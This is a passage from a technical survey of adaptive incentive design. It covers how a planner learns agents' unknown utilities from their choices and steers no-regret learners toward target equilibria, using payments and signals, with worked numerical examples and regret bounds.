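The search ends as soon as the designer finds payments that work, so the designer may never learn the agent's true rewards. Ana accepted the first offer of 3, so a designer content to pay 3 could have stopped there without knowing whether her gain was 1 or 2.9. Similarly, a shop can find prices at which a customer buys the basket of goods it wants to sell without learning how the customer values every other basket.

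A designer without a fixed target has a harder time justifying when to stop. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) consider a designer who wants to induce the most valuable policy possible within a limited budget. Finding that policy is NP-hard even when the agent's rewards are known, because the designer must choose the most valuable changes in behaviour that fit the budget, as in the knapsack problem. When the rewards are unknown, the designer may need to keep searching after a successful offer, since the true rewards might allow a better policy. It keeps the best payments found so far and stops when no reward function that is still possible would allow a worthwhile improvement.

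In experiments with simulated children, their best rule needed fewer than 7 rounds on average at every problem size they tried, up to 16 states. Computation was the bottleneck. Solving the optimisation problem took about 20 seconds with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20 states.

Both methods require an agent that plans perfectly, has stable preferences, and responds to each offer without considering how its response will affect the next offer. Zhang and Parkes expect mild violations of these assumptions to do little harm. They left games with several agents to later work.

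### Fitting a formula to several players

With several players, each player's response depends on what the others do, and the designer sees only the resulting equilibrium. In *Adaptive Incentive Design* (2018; journal version 2020), Ratliff and Fiez address this by assuming that each player's utility function has a known form with unknown coefficients. The designer estimates the coefficients from the players' decisions and adjusts the incentives while learning. Ratliff and Fiez prove convergence with and without noise, both for players in Nash equilibrium and for players who follow simple myopic rules.

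One farmer is enough to show how a formula helps. Suppose the designer knows that draining $x$ tonnes saves Ana $ax - bx^2$, but knows neither $a$ nor $b$. At a tax of $p$ per tonne, she drains until the last tonne saves her exactly the tax, so

$$a - 2bx = p.$$

She drains 5 tonnes when the tax is 2 and 3 tonnes when it is 6. This gives two equations, $a - 10b = 2$ and $a - 6b = 6$, so $a = 12$ and $b = 1$. The designer can now calculate the tax for any target. A target of 4 tonnes requires a tax of 4, which Ana has never faced.

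The designer gets an equation rather than just an inequality when Ana chooses a quantity instead of answering yes or no, unless she chooses the smallest or largest amount possible. For example, at a tax of 20 she drains nothing, so the designer learns only that $a$ is at most 20.

The designer also has to vary the tax. If it had charged 2 for a thousand seasons, it would have only the first equation, repeated. Both $a = 12$, $b = 1$ and $a = 7$, $b = 0.5$ satisfy that equation, but the first pair requires a tax of 4 to reach the target of 4 tonnes, and the second requires a tax of 3. Control engineers call this variation "excitation". Many earlier methods for adaptive incentive design required excitation to persist at full strength, so the designer had to keep experimenting long after finding good incentives.

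### Experimenting less and less

The framework of Vasileiou and colleagues lets the planner experiment less and less often. Each player chooses a number from a bounded interval, such as how many tonnes of run-off to release. Let $\ell_i(x)$ be player $i$'s cost when the players choose $x$. The planner knows that the player's marginal cost is a polynomial, $\partial \ell_i / \partial x_i = \theta_i \cdot \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ lists products of the players' actions up to a known degree and $\theta_i$ contains the unknown coefficients. The costs must also curve upwards strongly enough that the game always has exactly one equilibrium.

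The planner has a target $x^\dagger$ and wants to collect a certain payment $u_i^\dagger$ from each player there. It charges

$$\gamma_i(x) = p_i x_i + (u_i^\dagger - p_i x_i^\dagger).$$

If the target is 4 tonnes and no payment is due at the target, Ana's bill for draining $x$ tonnes would be $4x - 16$. She would pay 4 for draining 5 tonnes and receive 4 for draining 3.

In an equilibrium where no player is at an end of its interval, $\theta_i \cdot \Phi(x) + p_i = 0$ for each player. The planner fits the coefficients $\theta_i$ to these equations by least squares, using only rounds in which no player chose an end of its interval. It usually sets the $p_i$ that its current estimates imply. When the information collected so far falls below a slowly rising threshold, it sets the $p_i$ at random until the information reaches the threshold again.

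With the setting that has the best regret bound, the number of random rounds among the first $t$ grows like $\sqrt t \log t$. Ignoring constants, this is about 9% of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4% of the first million.

Regret here is the shortfall against a planner who knew every coefficient from the start. If $\Psi(x, u)$ is the social cost of actions $x$ and payments $u$, it is

$$\mathcal R_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \big(\Psi(x_\tau, u_\tau) - \Psi(x^\dagger, u^\dagger)\big)^2.$$

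Vasileiou and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, $\mathcal R_t$ grows no faster than $\sqrt t \log t$, so the average per round tends to zero. This average is of squared shortfalls, so a shortfall of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. The bound on the plain average shortfall declines more slowly, at roughly $t^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The bound on the error of the coefficients declines equally slowly. Their earlier paper, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), defined regret as the accumulated tracking error instead.

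Noise can enter in two ways. A separate body, such as a statistical agency, may have imperfect records of the incentives, which ordinary least squares can handle. The players' own costs may also fluctuate, which adds noise to the choices the planner learns from and biases the estimates. In that case, the planner issues each experimental incentive three times. It combines two of the responses so that their independent errors don't build up into a bias, and uses the other to check that the players were far enough from the extremes.

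In simulations with three players and cubic costs, the planner had to learn 30 coefficients. Over 10 runs, the errors and the regret fell at about the predicted rates. With 20 players and the same kind of formula, the planner would have to learn 4,620 coefficients.

Another simulation tested what happens when the planner assumes the wrong formula for the players' costs. The two players' costs were made of cosines, but the planner fitted a polynomial. The incentives came close to the right ones, but more data did not remove the remaining error. The proof of vanishing regret does not cover this case, which is presumably the usual one outside a simulation.

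### When today's actions change tomorrow's game

Pollution accumulates, so a country's emissions this month affect everybody's costs next month. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games where actions have such delayed effects. The players share a state, such as the pollution in several seas, which changes linearly with their actions. Each player's cost is quadratic in its own effort and in the distance between the state and the one it prefers. The planner knows how the state evolves but not the players' preferences.

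Play is divided into seasons. At the start of each season, the planner announces payments that depend on the state and on each player's actions, and the players commit to equilibrium plans for the whole season. Afterwards, the planner sees a noisy record of what happened. It also wants its taxes and subsidies to cancel out. If it knew the players' preferences, it could choose from a family of payments that achieve the target and balance the budget exactly.

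Instead of alternating between experiments and its best estimate, this planner adds a small random amount to every payment and lets it shrink over time. In season $h$ it has size $h^{-\gamma}$. (This $\gamma$ is a rate of decline, not a discount factor.) The regret is the average excess social cost per season, without squares. If the state consists of $n$ numbers, then after $H$ seasons the average regret is at most of the order

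$$(\log\log H)\,H^{-1+4n\gamma} + H^{-2\gamma}.$$

The first term comes from errors in the estimates and the second from the random amounts. Shrinking the random amounts faster reduces the second term but leaves the planner with worse estimates. The best compromise is $\gamma = 1/(4n+2)$, which makes the regret fall roughly like $H^{-1/(2n+1)}$. Halving this bound takes 32 times as many seasons with two seas and about two million times as many with ten. The bound on the budget imbalance falls even more slowly. Actual performance may be much better than these worst cases, but unless the state is very simple, the "no regret" guarantee ensures low regret only after a very large number of seasons.

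The simulation has three countries, two seas and seasons of 15 periods. When the planner added random amounts to the payments, its estimates of the countries' preferences kept improving, and average regret and budget imbalance approached zero. A planner that added no random amounts and always used its best estimate soon stopped learning, and its estimates remained much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues compare the two planners' estimates but not their social costs. Every season began with the same pollution, so the planner had to achieve the same plan each time. A planner with poor estimates might still have come close to it.

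### What choices cannot reveal

Some parts of a utility function never affect its owner's choices, so even unlimited experiments with payments cannot uncover them. Let $a_i$ be player $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ the actions of the others, and add to the player's utility any amount that depends only on what the others do:

$$U_i'(a_i, a_{-i}) = U_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + W_i(a_{-i}).$$

When player $i$ compares two of its own actions, $W_i$ appears on both sides and cancels:

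$$U_i'(a_i, a_{-i}) - U_i'(b_i, a_{-i}) = U_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - U_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

Two games are strategically equivalent if every player's utility differences between its own actions are the same in both. They have the same dominant strategies and Nash equilibria, even after a designer adds the same payments to both. Vasileiou and colleagues estimate only the part of each cost that varies with the player's own action, and call the rest "strategically irrelevant".

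A fact that has no effect on a player's behaviour may still determine which outcome is best for welfare. Suppose cleaning up her run-off would lower Ana's utility by 2, and leaving it would lower Ben's by either 1 or 3. Ben has no decision to make.

| | Ana's utility | Ben's, if harm is 1 | Total | Ben's, if harm is 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana cleans** | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Ana does not clean** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

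In both cases Ana cleans if someone pays her at least 2, and otherwise she doesn't. A series of offers will reveal her cost to any precision, but nothing about the harm. Cleaning lowers the total if the harm is 1 and raises it if the harm is 3.

A designer with its own target can ignore this. If a law requires clean water, the designer needs to know only how to get Ana to clean, which it can learn from her choices. The same is true of a planner who wants 4 tonnes of run-off, or an advertiser who wants certain links. A designer who wants the highest total has to learn about Ben from another source. It could measure the damage, or ask him under the VCG mechanism. If it can do neither, it can rely on a prior. In this example, cleaning has the higher expected total if the probability that the harm is 3 exceeds one half.

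The designer could also give Ben a choice that depends on the harm. Suppose he can buy a filter that protects him completely, and the designer sets its price at 2. If Ana leaves her run-off uncleaned, Ben buys the filter when the harm is 3 but not when it is 1. The harm now affects the difference between the payoffs of two of his actions, so his behaviour reveals it.

Both 2026 frameworks give the planner its social cost in advance, so the "social optimum" that the players approach is the planner's target, whether or not it is best for them. In the pollution simulation, the planner gives the countries' efforts the same weights as the countries privately do, although it is not supposed to know those weights. But its weights on pollution are lower than the sum of the countries' weights.

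That planner could in principle do better, because the countries' choices reveal more than Ana's do. Each country's cost depends on the total pollution in the seas, including its own. Its efforts to reduce its own pollution therefore show how much it dislikes pollution in general, whether its own or its neighbours'. The planner could add up the estimated costs and aim for the lowest total, although Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantees for a target fixed beforehand.

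The inference depends on the assumption that a tonne of pollution harms a country equally whoever released it. Suppose Ben also farms, and treats his own run-off for a payment of 1 although treatment costs him 2. The designer can conclude that his own run-off harms him by at least 1. If Ana uses a more poisonous fertiliser, her run-off may harm him by 3, but he would behave the same way.

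## Steering learning players with known and unknown utilities, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, computer scientists have studied steering, in which a designer pays players who learn by repetition in each round so that their play approaches a target outcome. They first assumed that the designer knows the players' utilities, and later found a way to learn them during play. Each response reveals less about a player's utility than it would if the player considered only the current offer, because a learning player's choices also depend on payments it received long ago.

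### Regret

In the game with two servers, a user alone gets 6 on the fast server and 4 on the slow one, and users who share a server get half as much each. Suppose user 2 spends two rounds on the fast server and three on the slow one, and user 1 reacts a little late.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User 2's choice** | fast | fast | slow | slow | slow | |
| **User 1's choice** | slow | slow | slow | fast | fast | |
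| **User 1's payoff** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 22 |
| **Payoff from always choosing fast** | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| **Payoff from always choosing slow** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Regret is the shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. If $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the player chose, then

$$R(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\right].$$

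User 1's regret is 24 − 22 = 2, or 0.4 per round. Regret can also be negative. If user 1 had moved to the fast server one round earlier, the total would have been 26, more than either fixed action would have earned.

A no-regret learner's average regret falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. One common method, multiplicative weights, chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of the total payoff that action would have earned so far. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 83, or 0.008 per round. But low regret doesn't determine where the players end up. The two users could settle on either way of using different servers and have no regret.

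### Payments that fade

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) studies a designer who knows every player's utility and wants the players to reach a particular Nash equilibrium. The designer can pay the players but not tax them, and wants them to follow the target equilibrium in nearly every round while the average payment tends to zero.

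No fixed total budget is enough. Suppose the designer wants user 1 on the fast server and user 2 on the slow one, but they have settled on the reverse. To disturb this equilibrium, the designer must promise user 1 at least 1 for joining user 2 on the fast server, or promise user 2 at least 4 for joining user 1 on the slow one. The users can collect the money whenever the designer makes such an offer and otherwise stay in the old equilibrium. Each payment they collect adds only a limited amount of regret, and the budget runs out after a limited number of payments. The users can then stay in the wrong equilibrium forever.

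The total payment must therefore grow, but it can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For games in which each player moves once, Zhang, Farina and colleagues adapt the promised payments of k-implementation. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the designer pays a player who follows the target a small bonus $\alpha$ if everyone else follows it too, and $1 + \alpha$ if someone else does not. A player who departs from the target receives no payment. Following the target is then better by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do.

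A learner whose total regret is at most $R(T)$ can therefore depart from the target in at most about $R(T)/\alpha$ rounds. A smaller bonus costs less when everyone follows the target, but it allows more departures, and each one can require the designer to pay the other players $1 + \alpha$. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the best compromise is a bonus that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. The average payment per round then also shrinks toward zero, which is possible only because the target is an equilibrium. For two players with regret of at most $\sqrt T$, the bound on the average payment to each is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.057 after a hundred million, while the bound on the total rises from about 180,000 to 5.7 million.

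### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, such as poker, a player's strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise. If the designer can see these plans, it can pay player $i$

$$\alpha\, d_i \cdot x_i + \left[u_i(x_i, d_{-i}) - u_i(x_i, x_{-i})\right] - \min_{x_i'}\left[u_i(x_i', d_{-i}) - u_i(x_i', x_{-i})\right].$$

Here $d$ is the target, $x$ is what the players actually do, and the product $d_i \cdot x_i$ measures how closely player $i$ follows its part of the target. The first term is again a small bonus. The second makes up the difference between the player's payoff and what it would have been if everyone else had followed the target. This second term can be negative, so the third keeps the payment from falling below zero. The player's own choice cannot change the third term, so it doesn't affect the player's incentives.

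The same formula works for the servers. Suppose user 1 should take the fast server and user 2 the slow one, but user 2 has chosen the fast one.

| | User 1 chooses fast | User 1 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff in the game** | 3 | 4 |
| **Payoff if user 2 had followed the target** | 6 | 2 |
| **Second term** | 3 | −2 |
| **Third term** | 2 | 2 |
| **Total payment, with the bonus** | $5 + \alpha$ | 0 |
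| **User 1's final payoff** | $8 + \alpha$ | 4 |

The fast server is now better by $4 + \alpha$, where 4 is the advantage it would have had if user 2 had obeyed and $\alpha$ is the bonus. When user 2 obeys, the second and third terms are zero, so the designer pays only $\alpha$.

Steering is harder when the designer sees only the moves that players make, not the rest of their plans. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show this with a game in which $n$ hunters choose between stag and hare. The game starts in one of $n + 1$ equally likely situations. In $n$ of them, only one hunter chooses, and gets 1/2 for hare or 0 for stag. In the last one, the hunters choose in turn, starting with one picked at random. If anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything, but if all choose stag, each gets 1. The hunters don't know which situation they are in.

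The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose stag, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium. To move hunters away from hare, the designer could pay them simply for choosing stag, but the payments would have to continue after everyone had switched. The only useful payment that stops once everyone chooses stag goes to a hunter who starts the joint hunt with stag and sees the next hunter choose hare. This situation is so rare that, with $n$ hunters, the payment must be at least $n/2$. For 100 hunters, that is 50 times the highest payoff in the game. No fixed limit on payments is therefore enough for every game, but steering becomes possible if the limit rises with the number of rounds.

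The table gives the rates for learners whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$. These rates bound both the average payment and the distance from the target.

| What the designer sees | Largest payment | Bounds shrink like | Rounds needed to halve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full plans, or games with one move each** | fixed | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| **Only the moves made, in games with several moves** | grows like $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | 256 times as many |
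| **Full plans, with the target computed during play** | fixed | $T^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as many |

If the target requires players to randomise, payments alone may fail. Suppose two players each get 1 for choosing the same action and −1 otherwise, and the designer prefers the equilibrium in which both toss a coin. Players who always coordinate have no regret, and payments that fade cannot move them to that equilibrium. The designer can succeed by also recommending actions privately, because following advice is a definite choice even when the advice is random. With advice, the designer can reach any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator who sees the whole game makes private recommendations and nobody gains by disobeying.

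Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the version of the steering method for designers who see only the players' moves. Their benchmark games included three-player poker, a game in which a smuggler can bribe a sheriff, and one in which two drivers compete for passengers. The simulated players used CFR+, an algorithm developed for poker. The designer made no payments for ten rounds, then adjusted the bonus according to how far the players still were from the target. A fixed payment limit of 8 or less usually brought them exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. Higher limits made steering faster but more expensive. These results are much better than the guarantees, which cover every no-regret algorithm, but the simulations tested only CFR+.

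In games where each player moves once, the designer can calculate the payments without knowing anything about the utilities except their upper limit of 1. It must still know that its target is an equilibrium, because a player who could gain 0.2 by deviating alone would learn to do so once the bonus fell below 0.2.

### Why a well-chosen offer can mislead

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. The designer knows the players' possible actions, but knows only that their utilities lie between 0 and 1. In every round, it adds a payment to each action without announcing the payments in advance, and observes what the players choose. The players may use any no-regret algorithm, may coordinate with each other, and need not know their own utilities at the start. Since choices reveal only utility differences between a player's own actions,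 the designer learns the game up to strategic equivalence.

The designer found Ana's treatment costs by raising or lowering an offer until she changed her action. This method can give the wrong answer when the player is a learner. Suppose leaving her run-off untreated is worth 1 to Ana and treating it is worth 0. For 100 rounds, the designer pays her 2 for treating, so she learns to treat, and treating builds up a lead of 100 in total payoff. The designer then cuts the payment to 0.5. Leaving is now better by 0.5 per round, but its total takes another 200 rounds to catch up. If Ana treats throughout, she has no regret after 300 rounds, because always leaving would have earned the same. A designer who watched her accept 0.5 for those 200 rounds would conclude that treating costs her at most 0.5, when it costs her 1.

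Waiting longer does not solve the problem. If Ana had instead switched as soon as the payment fell, her regret after 300 rounds would be −100. She could then treat for the next 200 rounds, losing 0.5 each time, and still have no positive regret. The designer could not reliably infer her utility from her choices in those rounds.

### A game between designer and player

Zhang, Chen and colleagues let the designer play a zero-sum game against the learner. The learner tries to maximize its utility plus the payment, and the designer chooses payments to minimize this sum. To prevent the designer from paying nothing, the payments for the $m$ actions must add up to $m$, and each must lie between 0 and 2.

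Subtracting the average utility from each action's utility doesn't change Ana's choices, and it makes her utilities 0.5 for leaving and −0.5 for treating. The designer's best payments are 0.5 for leaving and 1.5 for treating, because both actions then give her a total of 1. With any other permitted payments, one of the actions would give her more than 1. In general, the best payments are $p = \mathbf 1 - u$, where $u$ lists the centred utilities and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones, so a designer that finds these payments can calculate $u$ from them.

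The designer can look for these payments without knowing $u$. After each round it sets

$$p^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal P}\left[p^t - \eta x^t\right],$$

where $x^t$ contains the probabilities with which the player chose each action and $\eta$ is a small step size. The designer lowers the payment for whatever the player has just chosen. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal P}$ then moves the result to the nearest permitted list of payments, which here means sharing the money saved equally between the two actions.

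Suppose $\eta = 0.2$, so the payment for the chosen action falls by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.1, unless they have reached their limits. Ana starts by leaving and then always picks the action that would have earned more in total so far, switching when the totals are equal. This rule is cruder than a no-regret algorithm, but it also takes all past rounds into account.

| Round | Payment for leaving | Payment for treating | Total from leaving | Total from treating | Ana's choice |
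|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | leaves |
| **6** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | leaves |
| **11** | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | leaves |
| **12** | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | treats |
| **17** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | treats |
| **22** | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | treats |
| **Average of all 22** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | |

Ana switches long after treating has become the better action, so the payments overshoot. A designer who relied on the payments at the time she switched would estimate her cost of treating at 2. The average payments differ by 1, which is her true cost.

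Averaging the payments works for every no-regret learner because the update is itself a no-regret algorithm for the designer. Paying $\mathbf 1 - u$ in every round would have held the player's total, utility plus payment, to 1 per round, so the player's average total cannot be much above 1. The player also has little regret, so no fixed action would have earned much more than 1 on average. The actions' average totals have a mean of exactly 1, so if none is far above 1, none can be far below it. Each action's average payment must therefore be close to 1 minus its utility.

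If the player's regret is at most $C\sqrt T$, the designer learns the utilities to within $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds of the order

$$\frac{m^3 + C^2m^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds and, because payments continue throughout, costs about four times as much. Ana collects 22 in the 22 rounds of the example. In some games, the designer cannot learn the utilities for much less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe a player who can switch off everybody else's game and gains 1 by doing so. The designer must pay that player at least 1 in every round that reveals anything about the others.

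Payments make this possible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues contrast their result with games in which a leader can influence a learning follower only through the leader's own actions. In general, such a leader cannot learn the follower's utility without knowing more about the follower's algorithm.

### Separating the players with signals

When several players learn at once, the value of Ana's actions depends on what Ben does, so the designer studies one player at a time. To learn Ana's utilities when Ben treats, the designer sends Ben the signal "treat" and pays him 2 for obeying. His utilities differ by at most 1, so obeying is always better by at least 1 and he seldom disobeys. Ana receives a neutral signal and the adjusting payments from the table. The designer repeats this with Ben not treating, then studies Ben the same way, for four phases in total.

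The method assumes that players have no regret for each signal separately. Without signals, Ben could build up a large negative regret while the designer was studying Ana. When the designer then studied Ben, he could make choices that revealed nothing and still have no regret overall.

Signals would also make the binary search work, because if the designer sent a new signal with each new offer, the player would treat each offer as a separate problem. With one player, however, this takes more rounds than the averaging method, which needs no signals.

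### What happens as players are added

Let $M$ be the number of action profiles and $m$ the largest number of actions any player has. With $n$ players, the proof by Zhang, Chen and colleagues gives an upper bound on the number of rounds of the order

$$\frac{n m^3M^3 + n^4m^4M^2C^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is polynomial in $M$, but $M$ grows exponentially with the number of players. With $n$ players who each have two actions, $M = 2^n$, and there is a separate utility difference to learn for each player and each combination of the others' actions.

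A lower bound shows that much of this growth is unavoidable. When players don't randomise, the designer sees one action profile per round, which carries at most $n$ bits if each player has two actions. Suppose the designer wants an error of at most 0.05 and each unknown difference could be any of 11 values. Identifying each difference then takes about 3.5 bits, so the designer needs at least about $3.5 \times 2^{n-1}$ rounds.

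| Players | Action profiles | Differences to learn | Fewest possible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| **10** | 1,024 | 5,120 | about 1,800 |
| **20** | about 1 million | about 10 million | about 1.8 million |
| **30** | about 1.1 billion | about 16 billion | about 1.9 billion |

At one round per second, the minimum is three weeks for 20 players and 59 years for 30. The upper bound is far higher. With $C = 1$ and constants left out, it is about $10^{14}$ rounds for ten players, and each additional player multiplies it by roughly eight. These figures apply to games with no known structure. If delays depend only on how many drivers use each road, the designer has far fewer numbers to learn.

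A second limit applies even with one player. A learner who may fall short by $C\sqrt T$ in total can behave for $T$ rounds as if its utilities were slightly different, and no observer could detect this. Learning the utilities to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds.

### Correlated equilibrium with payments

A designer who starts without knowing the players' utilities cannot specify a target equilibrium in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead give the designer its own utility function, $U_0$, and have it maximise $U_0$ minus the payments. This objective also allows payments that do not shrink to zero over time. In the lake example, a designer who values each farmer's treatment at 6 benefits from paying both farmers 3 in every round.

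The best result such a designer can aim for is a correlated equilibrium with payments. The designer draws a list of recommended actions $a$ from a distribution $\mu$, tells each player only its own part, and promises a payment $P_i$ that may depend on everyone's recommendations and actions. Nobody may gain by disobeying. The designer's value is

$$F(\mu, P) = \mathbb E_{a \sim \mu}\Big[U_0(a) - \sum_i P_i(a,a)\Big],$$

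where $P_i(a,a)$ is the payment when the players are told $a$ and do $a$. If the utilities are known, a linear program finds the highest value, $F^*$, in time polynomial in $M$.

Payments that depend on the recommendations can be cheaper than payments that depend only on actions. In an example adapted from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, two food vans each choose between the square and the harbour. Van 1 gets a payoff of 1 if they are in different places, and van 2 gets 1 if they are in the same place. The council must never have both vans on the square, and is otherwise indifferent. It recommends one of the following pairs, each with probability 1/3.

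| Van 1 | Van 2 | Payment to van 2 for obeying |
|---|---|---|
| square | harbour | 0 |
| harbour | square | 1 |
| harbour | harbour | 0 |

When van 2 is sent to the square, it knows that van 1 is at the harbour. Van 2 would rather be at the harbour too, so it needs the payment of 1. When van 2 is sent to the harbour, van 1 is equally likely to be in either place, so van 2 has no reason to disobey. If the council paid van 2 for being on the square regardless of the recommendation, van 2 would go there for the money even when sent to the harbour, and might meet van 1. The scheme costs the council 1/3 per round on average, and no scheme that ignores the recommendations can match that.

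### Learning first and steering afterwards

The complete algorithm has two stages. The designer learns the utilities to within $\varepsilon$, calculates the best correlated equilibrium with payments for its estimates, and steers the players to it for the remaining rounds. It adds $2\varepsilon$ to each payment to cover its own errors, plus a bonus $\rho$ to make obedience strictly better. If each learning phase lasts $L$ rounds, the average loss compared with $F^*$ is at most a polynomial in $M$ and $C$ times

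$$\frac{L}{T} + \frac{1}{\sqrt L} + \rho + \frac{1}{\rho\sqrt T}.$$

The first two terms come from the time spent learning and the remaining errors. With $L = T^{2/3}$, both shrink like $T^{-1/3}$. The last two come from the bonus and from players who disobey while they are still learning to follow the advice. The best choice, $\rho = T^{-1/4}$, makes both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, which is slower. The whole bound therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, the same rate as for a designer who knew the utilities from the start and used the same bonus.

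The time needed to learn the game still depends heavily on the number of players. If the game runs for a million rounds, each learning phase lasts 10,000 rounds. With two players who have two actions each, the designer needs four phases to learn the game, which take up 4% of the rounds. Ten such players would require 5,120 phases, or about 51 million rounds, far more than the million available.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that $F^*$ is the right standard. They show that against some no-regret learners, even a designer who knows the whole game can beat $F^*$ by at most order $T^{-1/2}$, again ignoring factors that depend on the game.

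### When the learning rule is unknown

People may not satisfy the no-regret assumption, since they tend to give recent experience too much weight. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) therefore study "Markovian" players, whose next strategy depends only on their present strategy and the current rewards. The designer knows the game and its utilities, but knows only that the players' learning rule belongs to a finite list $\mathcal F$.

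The designer gets a single run of $T$ steps with the real players and cannot start again. It can, however, practise on simulations of every rule in the list. It looks for a payment strategy $\psi$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathbb E_{\psi,f}\Big[\beta\, G(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big],$$

where $G(\pi_{T+1})$ is the value of the players' final strategies, $c_t$ is the cost of the payments in step $t$, and $\beta$ sets the importance of the goal relative to the cost. The payments may depend on everything that has happened so far, because the players' early reactions show which rule they are following.

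Huang and colleagues tested this in a game where two players each get 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the other player 4. The players learned at a random speed with a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the designer had 500 steps. The table shows how often the players came within 0.01 of the best total and the average cost of the payments.

| Payment strategy | Slow learners | Cost | Fast learners | Cost |
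|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Designed for slow learners** | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| **Designed for fast learners** | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| **Updates its belief about the speed** | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who assumes the players learn fast will usually fail if they learn slowly, and one who always prepares for slow learners will overpay fast ones. A designer who updates their belief about the players' learning speed mostly avoids both errors, but still fails with about one in eight pairs of slow learners.

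This method becomes impractical when the list of rules is long. In a second experiment, ten players could each be one of three types, which gives 59,049 combinations. Some types learned more slowly when payments were high, as if holding out for more money, but behaved like the others when payments were small. Huang and colleagues first chose payments that would reveal the types, then steered the players according to the most likely combination. The chosen payments identified the types almost perfectly after 30 steps, whereas random payments took more than 300.

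Methods for known and unknown utilities have different requirements, so neither problem is simply harder than the other. With unknown utilities, Zhang, Chen and colleagues need no list of learning rules, but they need players with low regret and often a very large number of rounds. Huang and colleagues can steer within 500 steps because they already know the utilities and have simulations of every possible learning rule.

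### Information as well as money

A designer who knows something the players do not can influence them by choosing what to reveal. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) study two players who decide whether to invest when only the designer knows whether conditions are good or bad. The designer knows the payoffs, sends a public signal about the conditions, and can add payments. Unlike the designer in the work of Zhang, Farina and colleagues, this one may choose a target that is not an equilibrium of any kind.

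The table shows which tools are enough to steer the players. "Fading" means the average payment tends to zero, and "not always" means there is at least one counterexample.

| Target | Information alone | Fading payments | Both | Constant payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strictly dominant actions** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Pure Nash equilibrium, no uncertainty** | – | yes | – | yes |
| **Bayes-correlated equilibrium** | not always | not always | yes | yes |
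| **Any outcome the designer chooses** | not always | not always | not always | yes |

The following example shows a limit of steering players with information. Suppose a player gets 1 for investing alone and 0 for not investing. If both players invest, each gets 2 in good conditions and −4 in bad ones, which are equally likely, so joint investment is worth −1 to each player on average. Signals can change what the players believe in a particular round, but not this average. If the designer wants both to invest every time, it must pay each of them at least 1 per round on average for as long as the game lasts.

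Yorulmaz and colleagues also use information once, before the repeated game begins, to give the players a better starting point. This speeds up convergence by a constant factor. For example, if there are two actions and the information raises the initial probability of the best one from 50% to 90%, their bound on how often the players miss the target falls by about 28% at any given time. The bound holds with 95% probability.

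A designer can also learn players' utilities by giving them information through signals and watching how they respond. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), by Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, belongs to a line of work that does this. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the players in this work choose the best response to their current beliefs. Their past payoffs do not distort their present choices, so the designer avoids the problem that made the search by halving fail.

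In the server game, suppose user 1 believes that user 2 will choose the fast server with probability $q$. The fast server is then worth $6 - 3q$ to user 1 and the slow one $2 + 2q$, so user 1 prefers the fast server until $q$ reaches $0.8$. From such responses the designer can infer that user 1 gains four times as much from choosing the fast server when user 2 is on the slow one as user 1 loses from choosing it when user 2 is also on it. That ratio is enough for a designer who only makes recommendations. To calculate payments, the designer would also need the scale of these gains and losses, which it can learn by offering money.

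### Open questions

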